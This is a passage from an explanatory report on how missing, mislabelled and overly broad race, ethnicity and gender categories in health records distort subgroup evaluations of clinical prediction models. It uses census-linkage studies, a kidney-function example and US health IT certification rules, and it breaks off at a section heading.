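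Optum merges "Other" and "Unknown" before researchers receive the data. Vititoe and colleagues therefore treated "Other/Unknown" as missing, which removed 18% of their 19,284 patients from the comparison by race. Of the Hispanic patients, 57.5% had no usable race. Treating the category as missing was more honest than reporting a result for "Other", but it meant the study could not report results for Native American or Pacific Islander patients. Researchers can also estimate a missing category from a patient's surname and address, but this introduces other errors.

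### Patients with more than one race

When a record has only one race field, a hospital can enter one of the patient's races or "multiracial", and either choice loses information. Of the 98,979 multiracial patients in N3C, only 3,764 (3.8%) had their individual races listed. Those patients had 101 different combinations of races, most commonly White and Black.

A "two or more races" group treats people of every multiracial background as one population. It puts someone with a Black and a White parent together with someone who is Japanese and Native Hawaiian, though they may share neither ancestry nor experience of discrimination, and the group's average may not describe either of them.

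A separate "multiracial" category can also make a small population disappear from a table. Cowden, Drake and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record*, surveyed the families of 561 patients at a children's hospital system in Kansas City. Caregivers described 42 children as American Indian or Alaska Native, while the hospital's records listed six. All 42 had at least one other identity, so a table of the caregivers' answers with a separate "multiracial" row would show no American Indian or Alaska Native children.

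Cowden and colleagues avoided this by counting each child in every group that the family named, a method from the US Census Bureau. They reported each group "alone", "in combination" with another, and as the total of both. For example, 142 children were only White and 115 were White and something else, for a total of 257. Because the groups overlap, they add up to more than the 561 children. In a subgroup analysis, a child who is Black and White would count towards the results of both groups, which can make those results look more alike. Statistical tests that assume separate groups would no longer apply. An analyst can avoid these problems by comparing only the "alone" groups and reporting the "in combination" results next to them.

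A third method is to rank the categories. Freed and colleagues counted a child who was Black and White as Black, and used a fixed order to choose one category for children with several minority backgrounds. This keeps each child in one category, but the researcher decides which part of the family's answer counts. It also resembles the old "one-drop rule", under which anyone with a Black ancestor was classified as Black. Tsalidis and colleagues note that scholars still argue over that rule.

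None of these methods works if the record has only one of the patient's races. In Kansas City, 26.8% of children had more than one identity according to their families, compared with 11.6% in the record. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers asked. They counted "Hispanic" as an identity, so a Hispanic White child had two, and they invited families to add any other words for the child's heritage or ancestry. But the record was also particularly poor for mixed backgrounds. It was correct for only 33% of the children who were White in combination with another identity, and 55% of those who were Black in combination. *Gaps in the Identification of Child Race and Ethnicity*, a smaller comparison in a children's emergency department, found 15 non-Hispanic multiracial children, and the record was wrong for all 15.

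### How often the record disagrees with the patient

There are two ways to measure the accuracy of a category, and they can give very different results. Sensitivity is the share of patients who say they are Black, for example, whom the record also lists as Black. The other measure is the share of patients listed as Black who say they are Black. At one of the Michigan systems, only 8 of 51 Middle Eastern children (16%) were listed as Middle Eastern in the record, but 8 of the 10 children listed as Middle Eastern (80%) were listed correctly.

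In a subgroup analysis, the first measure shows how many of a group's patients are missing from its results, and the second shows how many of the patients in those results belong to the group.

*Accuracy of race, ethnicity, and language preference in an electronic health record* (Klinger, Carlini and colleagues, 2015) used the first measure, comparing records with patients' own answers for 569 smokers at 13 primary care clinics, all from minority groups or on low incomes. Hudson and colleagues report that sensitivity was 83.8% for Hispanic patients and 70.9% for Black patients, which means the records missed nearly three in ten Black patients. The records correctly showed 98.8% of patients who were not Black as not Black.

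The English figures use the second measure. Razieh and colleagues linked four NHS data sources to the 2021 census, in which most people state their own ethnic group. The largest source covered 47.8 million people. The researchers left out anyone whose NHS entry was "not stated" or "not known". The table gives the share of patients in each NHS category who had the same category in the census.

| NHS category | Same category in the census |
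|---|---|
| White British | 96% or more |
| Bangladeshi | 93% or more |
| Pakistani | 87% or more |
| Indian | 83% or more |
| Chinese | 80% or more |
| Black African; Black Caribbean | 70% to 86% |
| Mixed categories | 75% or less |
| Any other ethnic group | 25% or less |
| Other Black | 19% or less |
| Gypsy or Irish Traveller | 6% or less |

At least three-quarters of the patients whom the NHS lists as "any other ethnic group" therefore chose a different group in the 2021 census. Razieh and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of hospital records with the 2011 census, which used five broad groups and found a similar pattern. Agreement was 98.7% for White patients and 27.5% for the "other" group.

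NHS general practice and hospital records often differ on which patients are "other". *Completeness, agreement, and representativeness of ethnicity recording* (Shiekh, Harley and colleagues, 2023) compared the two for 13 million people in England, using five broad groups. The records matched for 93.3% of patients overall, but of the patients whom general practices listed as "other", hospitals listed 15% as "other", 47% as White and 23% as Asian. An analysis of "other" patients would cover mostly different people depending on which record it used.

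Overall match rates are a poor guide to accuracy for small groups, because they depend heavily on how many patients are White. *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data*, a survey at an academic medical centre, found that the recorded race was wrong for only 13% of 117 patients, about 79% of whom were White.

Narrower categories also produce more errors. Across the four NHS sources, overall agreement with the census was 86% to 92% using 18 categories and 93% to 96% using five. Many errors are between neighbouring groups, such as Black African and Black Caribbean, and disappear when an analyst combines them. In Michigan, the record matched the parent's exact answer for 41% to 78% of children, depending on the health system. After Freed and colleagues reduced each answer to one broad category, the range was 79% to 88%.

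They warn that long lists of options make errors more likely. Their broad results only partly support this. The system with the lowest match rate, 79%, offered six race options, while the one with 49 options had a match rate of 82%. The system with six options also had the most children listed as "Other" or with no race, so a short list did not prevent poor data collection.

### Linking 5.86 million patients to the census

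*Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information on population health* (Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such errors change the health differences that researchers measure. The study used patient records from 1,290 US primary care practices from 2010 to 2021. The Census Bureau matched the patients to its own files by Social Security number, name, date of birth, sex and address, then replaced these details with an anonymous key. For 5.86 million patients, the researchers could compare the race and ethnicity in the clinic's record with an answer from a census or the American Community Survey, a large annual household survey. They used seven categories: Hispanic, five single races and multiracial.

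The clinics had no race or ethnicity recorded for 19.3% of these patients. The share was 17.7% for White patients, 35.2% for Asian patients and 39.1% for Pacific Islanders. No one could calculate these rates by race from the clinic records alone, because the records don't include the race of the patients counted as missing.

Among patients with an entry in both sources, 8.0% had different categories. The clinics recorded two-thirds of these patients as White, but the census recorded only 15% as White. The patients therefore looked less diverse in the clinics' records than they were.

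Multiracial patients matched least often. Of 127,160 patients who were multiracial in at least one source, only 640 were multiracial in both. The clinic had usually recorded one of the races the person reported to the census, and counting that as a match lowers the overall mismatch from 8.0% to 5.4%. Forms or software probably cause much of the mismatch for multiracial patients. Of the patients with one race at the clinic and several in the census, 86% attended large practices that had no multiracial patients on record. Similarly, ten practices accounted for 28% of the patients who were Hispanic in the census but not at the clinic.

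The researchers then calculated how common 50 diagnoses and other health care events were in each group, once with the clinics' categories and again with the census ones. The rates of type 2 diabetes changed considerably.

| | Clinic's category | Census category |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific Islander patients with diabetes | 13.7% | 17.0% |
| White patients with diabetes | 12.4% | 11.5% |
| Difference, in percentage points | 1.4 | 5.5 |

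With the clinics' categories, the difference was small enough to be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 3.0 points). With the census categories, it was four times as large, and the interval excluded zero (3.0 to 7.9).

Mislabelled patients and missing entries both contributed. The published counts imply that only about 18% of the patients whom clinics listed as Pacific Islanders were also Pacific Islanders in the census. Those patients had a diabetes rate above 20%, but the rest had less diabetes and lowered the group's rate. Patients who were White in the census but had no race in their clinic record had a rate of 7.1%, so including them lowered the White rate.

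Better labels sometimes lowered the recorded rate of an illness. With the census categories, the Pacific Islander rate of rhinitis fell by 4.8 points, and the Hispanic rate of high blood pressure fell by nearly 4 points. All these rates are based on diagnoses in clinic records, so they also reflect who goes to the doctor. The study did not test a clinical model.

Ouyang and colleagues do not assume the census answer is correct, because one member of a household usually fills in the form for everyone and people's answers change. Among 270,230 people who answered both the 2020 census and a community survey between 2019 and 2022, 5.1% had different categories in the two. They suggest that about 3 percentage points of the 8.0% mismatch may come from forms and software, and about 5 from people describing themselves differently on different occasions, but they could not separate the two. Caregivers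 may also report a different race or ethnicity from the one a teenager reports, as happened for 18 of 96 teenagers in Kansas City.

### What a wrong label does to a model's results

Suppose a model's true sensitivity is 80% in group A and 60% in group B. Suppose also that 100 patients with the disease are recorded as group B, but 30 of them belong to group A.

- The model flags 60% of the 70 patients who belong to B, which is 42.
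- It flags 80% of the 30 patients who belong to A, which is 24.
- It therefore flags 66 of the 100, and its sensitivity in group B appears to be 66%.

If everyone listed as group A does belong there, that group still shows 80%. The true gap of 20 points looks like 14.

Errors in the other direction shrink the gap further. Let *a* be the share of patients with the disease listed as A who belong to B, and *b* the share listed as B who belong to A. Then:

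apparent gap = true gap × (1 − *a* − *b*)

With *a* at 10% and *b* at 30%, the 20-point gap would appear to be 12 points. An error of 30% is plausible, since between 14% and 30% of the patients whom the NHS lists as Black African or Black Caribbean had a different category in the census.

A hospital that knows the error rates can calculate the true gap from the measured one. In the first example, dividing 14 by 0.7 gives 20. But the hospital needs the error rates among patients with the disease, which may differ from those among all patients.

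The formula also assumes that mislabelling is unrelated to the model's errors. The model must be equally likely to flag patients who belong to group A whether the record lists them as A or B. If it isn't, wrong labels can make a gap look larger. Suppose group A has 300 patients with the disease. The record lists 270 of them correctly, and the model flags 80% of these, or 216. It lists the other 30 as group B. These 30 rarely see a doctor, so the model has little information about them and flags only half, or 15. The true sensitivity in group A is then 77% (231 of 300). Group B has 70 patients with the disease, of whom the model flags 42, or 60% as before.

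| | True groups | Recorded groups |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity in group A | 77% | 80% |
| Sensitivity in group B | 60% | 57% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 17 | 23 |

The assumption may not hold in real records. In the census comparison, 22% of the patients with mismatched records were 65 or older, compared with 36% of those whose records matched. Patients with mismatched records were also more likely to live in the most socially vulnerable areas (24% against 15%). A model that works less well for younger or poorer patients would therefore make more errors for mislabelled patients. A hospital could check by asking a sample of patients for their race again and comparing the model's sensitivity in those with correct and incorrect records.

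## What is missed when records have no category for gender-diverse patients?

Many records have one field with only the options "male" and "female", which leaves no place for a gender-diverse patient's fuller answer. Asking the patient again can correct a wrongly recorded race, but it often can't fix this problem. A subgroup analysis then counts these patients as male or female, and nobody can pick them out. The field also affects their care, because many clinical models take sex as an input.

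### What one male/female field can mean

Mr Reyes, an invented patient, is a 50-year-old man who has taken testosterone for several years. He has changed the sex on his driving licence, but his birth certificate still lists him as female. The sex entered in his health record depends on which source the clerk uses.

| Clerk's source | What it describes | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Birth certificate | Sex recorded at birth | Female |
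| Driving licence | Legal sex, on that document | Male |
| Asking "Are you male or female?" | Whatever Mr Reyes thinks the hospital wants to know | Either |

Both entries are defensible, and a researcher who later sees only "M" or "F" can't tell what the letter refers to. The field's name may not help. In the OMOP research format, the column's name includes "gender", but the documentation defines it as biological sex at birth. A hospital that fills the column from driving licences records legal sex instead.

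The two-step question records sex and gender separately. The version that the National Academies recommended in 2022 begins with "What sex were you assigned at birth, on your original birth certificate?" The second step is a question about current gender, with the options "female", "male", "transgender" and "I use a different term", plus "Two-Spirit" for American Indian and Alaska Native respondents. Mr Reyes would answer "female" and then "male", and the difference between the two answers would identify him as transgender. A single question with the options "male", "female" and "transgender" would not identify him as transgender if he ticked "male", as many transgender men would.

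Recording both sex assigned at birth and gender identity still does not show a patient's legal sex, which an insurer may need to match a claim, or whether the patient takes hormones or has had surgery. The National Academies recommended a separate question for people with intersex traits, whose bodies do not fit the usual definitions of male or female.

Small errors also matter more here than for race, because the group is small. Suppose that 500 of a hospital's 100,000 patients are transgender and that all 500 answer correctly. If clerks enter the wrong sex or gender for just 1 in 500 of the other patients, they create 199 false mismatches between the two fields. The hospital would then count 699 patients as transgender, 28% of them wrongly. If the error rate is the same among patients with the disease that a model predicts, a true 20-point gap in sensitivity between transgender and other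 patients would look like about 14 points. Staff could avoid most of these errors by confirming the two answers with the patient whenever they differ.

### One blood test, two kidney results

Doctors judge how well the kidneys work by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), the volume of blood that the kidneys filter per minute, adjusted for body size. They usually calculate it from the level of creatinine in the blood. Muscles produce creatinine and the kidneys remove it, so a high level can mean either weak kidneys or a lot of muscle. The equation uses sex as a rough substitute for muscle mass.

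US laboratories commonly use an equation from 2021 known as CKD-EPI. For creatinine above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dl), it is:

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ *k*)^−1.2 × 0.9938^age, multiplied by 1.012 for a female patient

The constant *k* is 0.9 for male patients and 0.7 for female patients. Suppose Mr Reyes has a creatinine level of 1.4 mg/dl.

| Entry in the sex field | Calculation | eGFR |
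|---|---|---|
| Male | 142 × 0.588 × 0.733 | 61 |
| Female | 142 × 0.435 × 0.733 × 1.012 | 46 |

An eGFR below 60 that lasts for at least three months meets the definition of chronic kidney disease. If a repeat test gave the same result, Mr Reyes would meet this definition with "female" in his record, but not with "male" unless he had other signs of kidney damage. Laboratory software often takes the sex from the record automatically, so his eGFR could rise from 46 to 61 when a clerk updates his entry, with no change in his kidneys. At any creatinine level above 0.9, the equation gives a result about 25% lower for "female" than for "male" at the same age.

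It is unclear which result is more accurate. *The Effect of Gender-Affirming Hormone Therapy on Measures of Kidney Function* (Krupka, Curtis and colleagues, 2022) pooled studies of people who had started hormone treatment. After a year, creatinine had risen by an average of 0.15 mg/dl in transgender men and had not clearly changed in transgender women. If Mr Reyes's level was 1.25 before he took testosterone, the female version of the equation would have given him an eGFR of 53. The fall from 53 to 46 might reflect new muscle rather than damaged kidneys. But this does not show that the male version is right, because even after a year or more of testosterone he may have less muscle than the average man in the data behind the equation.

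To settle the question, researchers would have to measure filtration directly, for example by injecting a tracer and tracking how quickly the kidneys clear it. None of the studies that Krupka and colleagues pooled had done this. Meanwhile, a doctor can calculate the result with each sex entered and, if the two point to different decisions, order a test for cystatin C, a protein whose level depends less on muscle. In the CKD-EPI equation based on cystatin C alone, changing the entry from male to female lowers the result by only about 7%. Hormone treatment may also affect cystatin C, so the test reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

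### Why the data do not allow a proper test

No widely used clinical model seems to have been adequately tested on gender-diverse patients. Most of the fairness studies in Mahamadou and colleagues' review compared patients by sex, but separate results for male and female patients show almost nothing about this group. Suppose a model should flag 10,000 male patients, 50 of whom are transgender. If its sensitivity is 40% for the transgender patients and 80% for the others, its sensitivity for all the male patients is 79.8%.

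The main obstacle is that gender identity is often missing. In 2016, health centres that receive federal grants reported it to the US government for the first time. Grasso, Goldhammer and colleagues (2019), in *Required Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity Reporting by US Health Centers*, analysed that year's reports from 1,367 centres, which had 25.9 million patients. Gender identity was missing for 62.8% of patients and sexual orientation for 77.1%. Because reporting was new, these figures probably overstate how much of this data the centres lack today. But the centres had to report this information, and many hospitals and private practices did not have to.

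Patients whose gender identity is recorded may also differ from those whose gender identity is not. Tsalidis and colleagues note that collecting data on gender identity faces the same difficulties as collecting data on race. A clinic that specialises in transgender health will record gender carefully, and its patients will often be on hormones and have regular blood tests. A transgender patient who visits an emergency department once may have no gender identity recorded at all. A model tested on the clinic's patients could look more accurate than it is for patients like the one in the emergency department.

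When records have no gender field, researchers sometimes search for diagnoses such as gender dysphoria, or for hormone prescriptions, to find gender-diverse patients. This finds only people who sought treatment and whose doctor entered the right code, and it misses many non-binary people.

Even with a complete gender field, an analyst checking a model such as the kidney equation would need to know which hormones each patient takes and for how long. There is no reason to expect the equation to make the same error for a transgender man who has never taken testosterone as for Mr Reyes. A single "gender-diverse" row could also mislead, since opposite errors in transgender men and transgender women could cancel out. Splitting the row would show these errors, but each group would have fewer patients, making the results less certain.

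A model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital would be easier to test. The hospital already has records of the model's predictions and of which patients came back, so it would only need a reliable record of each patient's gender.

### US rules on gender fields since 2023

Certified EHR software already had to include a gender identity field before 2023. That December, ONC (the certification office, also called ASTP/ONC) issued the HTI-1 rule. It renamed the demographics criterion, updated its terms for sex, sexual orientation and gender identity, and added fields for the patient's pronouns, the name the patient uses, and a "sex parameter for clinical use" (ONC, *HTI-1 Overview Fact Sheet*, 2023).

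This last field addresses the problem with Mr Reyes's kidney test. It lets a clinician specify whether software should use male or female reference values for a particular purpose, based on evidence such as hormone levels or the patient's organs. His doctor could choose one setting for creatinine and another for a pelvic scan, without changing his sex or gender elsewhere in the record.

HTI-1 also adopted version 3 of the United States Core Data for Interoperability (USCDI), the federal list of data that certified software must be able to exchange. Developers were to update their products by January 1, 2026. After a government shutdown interrupted testing, ONC's *Certification Criteria Compliance Dates Enforcement Discretion Notice* (2025) gave them until the end of February.

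By then, ONC had stopped enforcing the gender fields. On January 20, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14168, which made it federal policy to recognise two sexes, male and female, and directed agencies to remove policies and forms that "promote or otherwise inculcate gender ideology". In a notice dated March 21, 2025, ONC said it would take no action over certified software that lacked any of five fields: gender identity, sexual orientation, pronouns, name to use, and sex parameter for clinical use. Software could also limit the sex field to two codes, female and male. With only those codes, it is still unclear whether an entry describes sex at birth or legal sex.

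The notice was to last 12 months, or until the government changed the regulation. ASTP/ONC proposed that change in December 2025 in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), known as HTI-5. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* listed the demographics criterion for revision rather than removal. The revision would have deleted the five fields, according to *ASTP/ONC's Year-End Moves Mark a Strategic Pivot in Federal Health IT Policy*, a law firm's analysis reprinted by Mondaq. ONC also proposed USCDI 3.1, a new version of the federal data list. It would remove or update the entries on sex, sexual orientation and gender identity to comply with the executive order, according to *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a fact sheet from AHIMA, the professional association for health records staff.

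ONC published the final HTI-5 rule on October 28, 2026, and most of it takes effect on December 28, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, the congressional watchdog. Landi (2026) reported in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that ONC had "significantly scaled back" its plans. The table compares the proposed and final rules, using counts from ONC's fact sheet on the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, and from Vaidya (2026), *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*.

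| | Proposed rule, December 2025 | Final rule, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Certification criteria removed | 34 of 60 | 14 |
| Certification criteria revised | 7 | 7 |
| Section on patient demographics | Yes | No |
| Section on USCDI 3.1 | Yes | No |

The missing sections suggest that ONC did not finalise the removal of the gender fields. The approval dates of the standards in the final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), also suggest this, because the latest is October 1, 2025, almost three months before ONC proposed to adopt USCDI 3.1.

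If so, the regulation still lists the five fields. The period in the 2025 notice ran out in March 2026, and ONC's list of enforcement notices does not include an extension. ONC seems unlikely to start enforcing a requirement for fields that it proposed to delete a year ago, but a developer who reads only the regulation would conclude that certified software still needs them.

These changes don't forbid anyone from recording gender, since the certification criteria apply only to software. Developers can keep the fields, and hospitals can use the two-step question. But a hospital that buys software without these fields may have to pay for a custom one, and when it sends Mr Reyes's record to another hospital, the receiving system may have nowhere to put his gender.

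### The case for and against recording gender

The clinical case for identifying gender-diverse patients in records is strongest where a decision depends on a patient's body. A program that sends cervical screening reminders to every patient listed as female will miss a transgender man who has a cervix but is listed as male, and will send needless reminders to transgender women listed as female. ONC's *HTI-1 Final Rule* listed more accurate and complete patient data and smaller health disparities among its reasons for introducing version 3 of the data list.

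Critics of the fields also appeal to clinical accuracy. Commenting on a proposed federal rule on health data, scholars at the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, argued that sex is "an objective fact" with obvious importance for medical care, and that sexual orientation and gender identity are not comparable (EPPC, 2024). They also objected that the health department had cited no evidence for its claim that recording sexual orientation and gender identity would reveal disparities and improve treatment.

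The first objection is a good argument against letting gender overwrite sex in a single field. If a clerk changes Mr Reyes's only entry to "male", his doctors lose information they may need. But the two-step question keeps the sex recorded at birth and labels it, so it addresses this concern better than an unlabelled male/female field does. The second objection is stronger. Few organisations have had complete enough data to test clinical models using these fields, so the benefit of doing so is still mostly a prediction. The kidney example shows that an error can be large enough to change a diagnosis, but not how many patients are harmed.

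The government's stated reason for dropping the fields in 2025 was compliance with the executive order, and the notice contained no clinical or cost argument. The aim of HTI-5 as a whole, according to ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule*, is to cut developers' costs under a separate order on deregulation. Landi puts the projected savings from the whole rule at $1.5 billion. Dropping five fields that many products already contain would probably account for little of that, though requiring developers to keep the fields working and exchange them does cost something.

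An entry for gender identity can reveal that a patient is transgender to every receptionist, insurer or researcher who opens the record, including people in the same small town. The authorities may obtain the record too. In 2023, Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee gave transgender patients' records to the state's attorney general, who was investigating medical billing. Patients who fear this have good reason not to disclose their gender identity, even when the information has clinical value.

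Hospitals can reduce the risk by explaining why they ask, accepting a refusal, and limiting who can see the answer. They can also record what a particular decision requires, such as whether a patient has a cervix, without displaying the patient's gender identity. These protections also limit subgroup analysis. If the patients who feel least safe decline most often, the hospital's tests of its models will underrepresent them.

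## How does a broad category hide differences in a model's performance?

A broad category can hide a model's errors even when every label in the record is correct. The category's sensitivity is an average over the detailed groups inside it, so a large group's results can mask a small group's, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. At one Boston hospital, performance usually varied more within broad categories than between them, though even the best possible models would probably have shown some of that variation.

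### A small group inside a large category

Suppose 1,000 patients recorded as "Asian" have a disease that a model should detect. Of these, 900 belong to one detailed group and 100 to another.

| | Patients with the disease | Flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 900 | 720 | 80% |
| Small group | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Whole category | 1,000 | 770 | 77% |

The model misses half of the small group's cases, but the category's sensitivity is only three points below the large group's. To get the category's figure, multiply each group's sensitivity by its share of the cases and add the results:

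0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%

Each group is weighted by its share of the patients who have the disease, so a group has little influence if it is small or if the disease is rare in it. The false positive rate works the same way, except that each group is weighted by its share of the patients without the disease.

This can mislead a hospital choosing between two models. Suppose a rival model has a sensitivity of 82% in the large group and 40% in the small one. Its sensitivity for the whole category is about 78%, so it looks slightly better, although it misses 60% of the small group's cases.

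A category's result also depends on the mix of patients in it. At a hospital where the group sizes were reversed, the first model's sensitivity for "Asian" patients would be 53%. The model would be no worse for any individual patient, but an analyst who saw only the broad category might conclude that it had failed to transfer to the new hospital.

Some studies still use only broad categories. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) reports false negative rates ranging from 37.2% for Asian patients to 40.5% for patients whose race was "Other" or unknown. The researchers made no correction because this gap was well below their limit of 10 percentage points. But the Asian rate would still be 37.2% if the model missed 70% of readmissions in a detailed group that accounted for 5% of Asian readmissions, and 35.5% among all other Asian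 patients. The data came from a hospital that records several detailed Asian groups, so the researchers could have checked each group's rate, although some groups would have been very small.

### Errors that cancel out

Suppose a broad category contains two smaller groups of 1,000 patients each, and a model predicts a risk of 6% for everyone. In the first group, 40 patients (4%) have the outcome, and in the second, 80 (8%) do. Across the category, 120 of 2,000 patients (6%) have it, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. But it overestimates the first group's risk by half and underestimates the second group's by a quarter. If doctors offer treatment at a predicted risk of 7% or higher, nobody in the second group will get it.

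Correcting the model for the whole category can increase its error in one of the groups. If the first group were three times as large as the second, 5% of the category would have the outcome, and the model would seem to overestimate risk slightly. Lowering every prediction from 6% to 5% would fix the category's average and bring predictions closer to the first group's true risk, but the model would then underestimate the second group's risk by three percentage points instead of two.

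*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found a similar problem in models that predict how Alzheimer's disease will progress. The models give a range that should contain a patient's later result a set share of the time, such as 90%. The ranges met this target overall but fell short for high-risk subgroups in 57 of 68 tests. Among patients with more severe symptoms, for example, a 90% range contained the true result only 83% of the time. Demographic subgroups had no shortfall on average, because better results elsewhere offset shortfalls of about 5 percentage points for patients aged 80 or over and up to 9 points for those with little education.

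### Why the AUROC is not an average

A broad category's AUROC can be much higher or much lower than the AUROC of every group in it. The AUROC measures how often the model ranks a patient who has the outcome above a patient who doesn't. In a broad category, many of these pairs contain patients from different groups, so the AUROC depends partly on how the model ranks one group against another.

Suppose a model gives these predicted risks, and each cell of the table contains the same number of patients.

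| | Patients with the outcome | Patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30% | 20% |
| Group B | 15% | 5% |

Within each group, every patient with the outcome has a higher predicted risk than every patient without it, so both AUROCs are 1. But the model wrongly ranks group B's patients with the outcome (15%) below group A's patients without it (20%). These comparisons make up a quarter of all pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without, so the AUROC for the two groups together is 0.75. Hospitals usually apply one cut-off to everyone, and in this example any cut-off low enough to catch group B's cases would also flag everyone in group A.

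A model can also have a higher AUROC across a broad category than within each of its groups. Suppose a category contains groups A and B, with 100 patients each, and 40 patients in A and 10 in B have the outcome. A model gives everyone in A a risk of 40% and everyone in B a risk of 10%. It can't rank patients within either group, so its AUROC is 0.5 in both. Across the category, its AUROC is 0.70, because when a patient with the outcome is compared with a patient without it from the other group, the one with the outcome is usually in A. A hospital could accept this model for the category even though it only tells the groups apart.

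*A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to measure ranking in a subgroup.

- Within-group measures compare the group's patients only with each other. This is what most studies report.
- Cross-group measures take each pair of groups in turn, comparing cases in one with non-cases in the other. With 26 groups, this gives 676 numbers.
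- Group-level measures, which they propose, use every pair that includes at least one patient from the group. This gives one number per group.

They used the US health records of 166,088 people to apply these measures to PREVENT, a set of equations that estimate the risk of heart disease and stroke. They calculated each measure both as an AUROC and as a concordance index, which also accounts for when the event happened.

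| | Black | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, within group | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.785 |
| AUROC, group level | 0.790 | 0.789 | 0.710 |
| Concordance index, within group | 0.777 | 0.776 | 0.769 |
| Concordance index, group level | 0.765 | 0.767 | 0.840 |

The within-group figures are nearly identical for all three groups. In the group-level figures, Asian patients stand out, with the lowest AUROC but the highest concordance index. The two measures conflict in the same way for Hispanic patients. Wang and colleagues do not explain the conflict, so it is unclear whether the equations are better or worse at ranking Asian patients against the rest of the population than at ranking other patients.

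When a group is small, its group-level AUROC also depends little on comparisons between its own members. Asian patients made up 9.4% of the people tested. If their share was the same among people with and without events, only about 5% of the pairs in their group-level AUROC compared two Asian patients. Wang and colleagues warn that estimates for small groups are very uncertain and that the measures do not capture calibration. They also tested only broad categories, with 16% of people in "Others".

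A model can have similar AUROCs across groups but make different errors in each. *meval* (2025), which introduces software for testing models on subgroups, examined a model that decides whether a chest X-ray is free of abnormalities. The AUROC did not differ significantly between racial groups, but the share of abnormal X-rays that the model correctly identified did. The model ranked the images about equally well within each group, but the same cut-off produced a different balance of errors.

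### A test on 418,000 emergency visits

*Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic comparison of clinical models across detailed groups. It used MIMIC-IV-ED, a public database of emergency visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Excluding children and visits with no triage score left 418,000 visits by 201,000 patients.

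The database has a single race field that also covers Hispanic ethnicity, and the hospital mainly fills it in when patients register. Patients could pick a broad option such as "Asian" or a detailed one such as "Asian - Chinese", and many picked the broad one.

| Broad category | Detailed groups | Patients | Patients with only a broad label | Visits with only a broad label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
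| Asian | Chinese, Indian, Southeast Asian, Korean | 11,211 | 45% | 39% |
| Black | Cape Verdean, African, Caribbean | 32,096 | 79% | 83% |
| Hispanic or Latino | Puerto Rican, Dominican, Guatemalan, Mexican, Salvadoran, Colombian, South American, Honduran, Central American, Cuban | 13,547 | 15% | 9% |
| White | Other European, Russian, Brazilian, Eastern European, Portuguese | 125,682 | 93% | 92% |

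The paper gives the percentages in the last column as shares of patients, but they match its counts of visits. Movva and colleagues treated the patients in each category who had only a broad label as a separate group, which raised the total from 22 groups to 26.

They tested predictions of three outcomes: admission to hospital (about 45% of visits), death in hospital or transfer to intensive care within 12 hours (6%), and a return to the emergency department within 72 hours (3%). Two of the five risk scores, NEWS and CART, are established formulas that use vital signs and age. The other three were machine-learning models, one for each outcome, that used 64 pieces of information, including age, sex, symptoms, earlier visits and existing illnesses, but not race. The researchers trained these models on 30% of the Boston data and tested them on the rest, repeating this with 1,000 random splits.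 No patient appeared in both the training and test data of the same split.

They measured the AUROC, the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve). Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, and recall is another name for sensitivity. The AUPRC summarizes precision as the cut-off for flagging patients falls and recall rises.

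For each broad category and outcome, they checked whether any detailed group's result differed significantly from the category's, after correcting for the number of comparisons. With four categories and three outcomes, they made 12 checks for each measure.

| Measure | Checks in which at least one detailed group differed |
|---|---|
| False positive rate | 12 of 12 |
| False negative rate | 8 of 12 |
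| AUPRC | 8 of 12 |
| AUROC | 6 of 12 |

The machine-learning models performed differently across detailed groups in 34 of 48 checks. When the researchers replaced these models with XGBoost, a more complex method that combines many decision trees, the total was 28. NEWS and CART also performed differently across these groups.

The admission model did worse by AUPRC for Colombian, Mexican and South American patients than for Hispanic patients as a whole, and better for Salvadoran patients. Predictions of all three outcomes were worse for Brazilian patients than for White patients as a whole. Within the Asian category, results for Korean and Southeast Asian patients often differed noticeably from the rest.

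For the study's best-known result, Movva and colleagues calculated each measure's standard deviation across the four broad categories and compared it with the standard deviation across the detailed groups within each category, averaged over the four categories. The variation within categories was larger for 9 of the 12 combinations of outcome and measure, sometimes more than twice as large. In those nine cases, an analysis using only the broad categories would have missed most of the variation.

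### Why group size was not the main cause

Movva and colleagues found little support for the explanation that performance differed because the models had too few examples of the smaller groups to learn from. For admission and for death or intensive care, group size was not significantly correlated with any of the four measures. For return visits, it was significantly correlated with only the AUPRC and the false positive rate.

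NEWS provides further evidence because it was not trained on the Boston data, yet the detailed groups ranked in almost the same order by its AUPRCs as by those of the machine-learning models for admission (a correlation of 0.93) and for death or intensive care (0.89). The correlation was weaker for return visits (0.56), which NEWS predicted poorly for everyone.

More data may not close gaps in performance between groups. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) tested models that predict death in hospital, using two databases that included records from the same Boston hospital. Adding training data from other types of admission had inconsistent effects on performance across racial groups, and in one case performance fell more for Hispanic patients than it rose for any group. Balancing the data did not explain the gaps between groups.

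### How outcome rates change the measures

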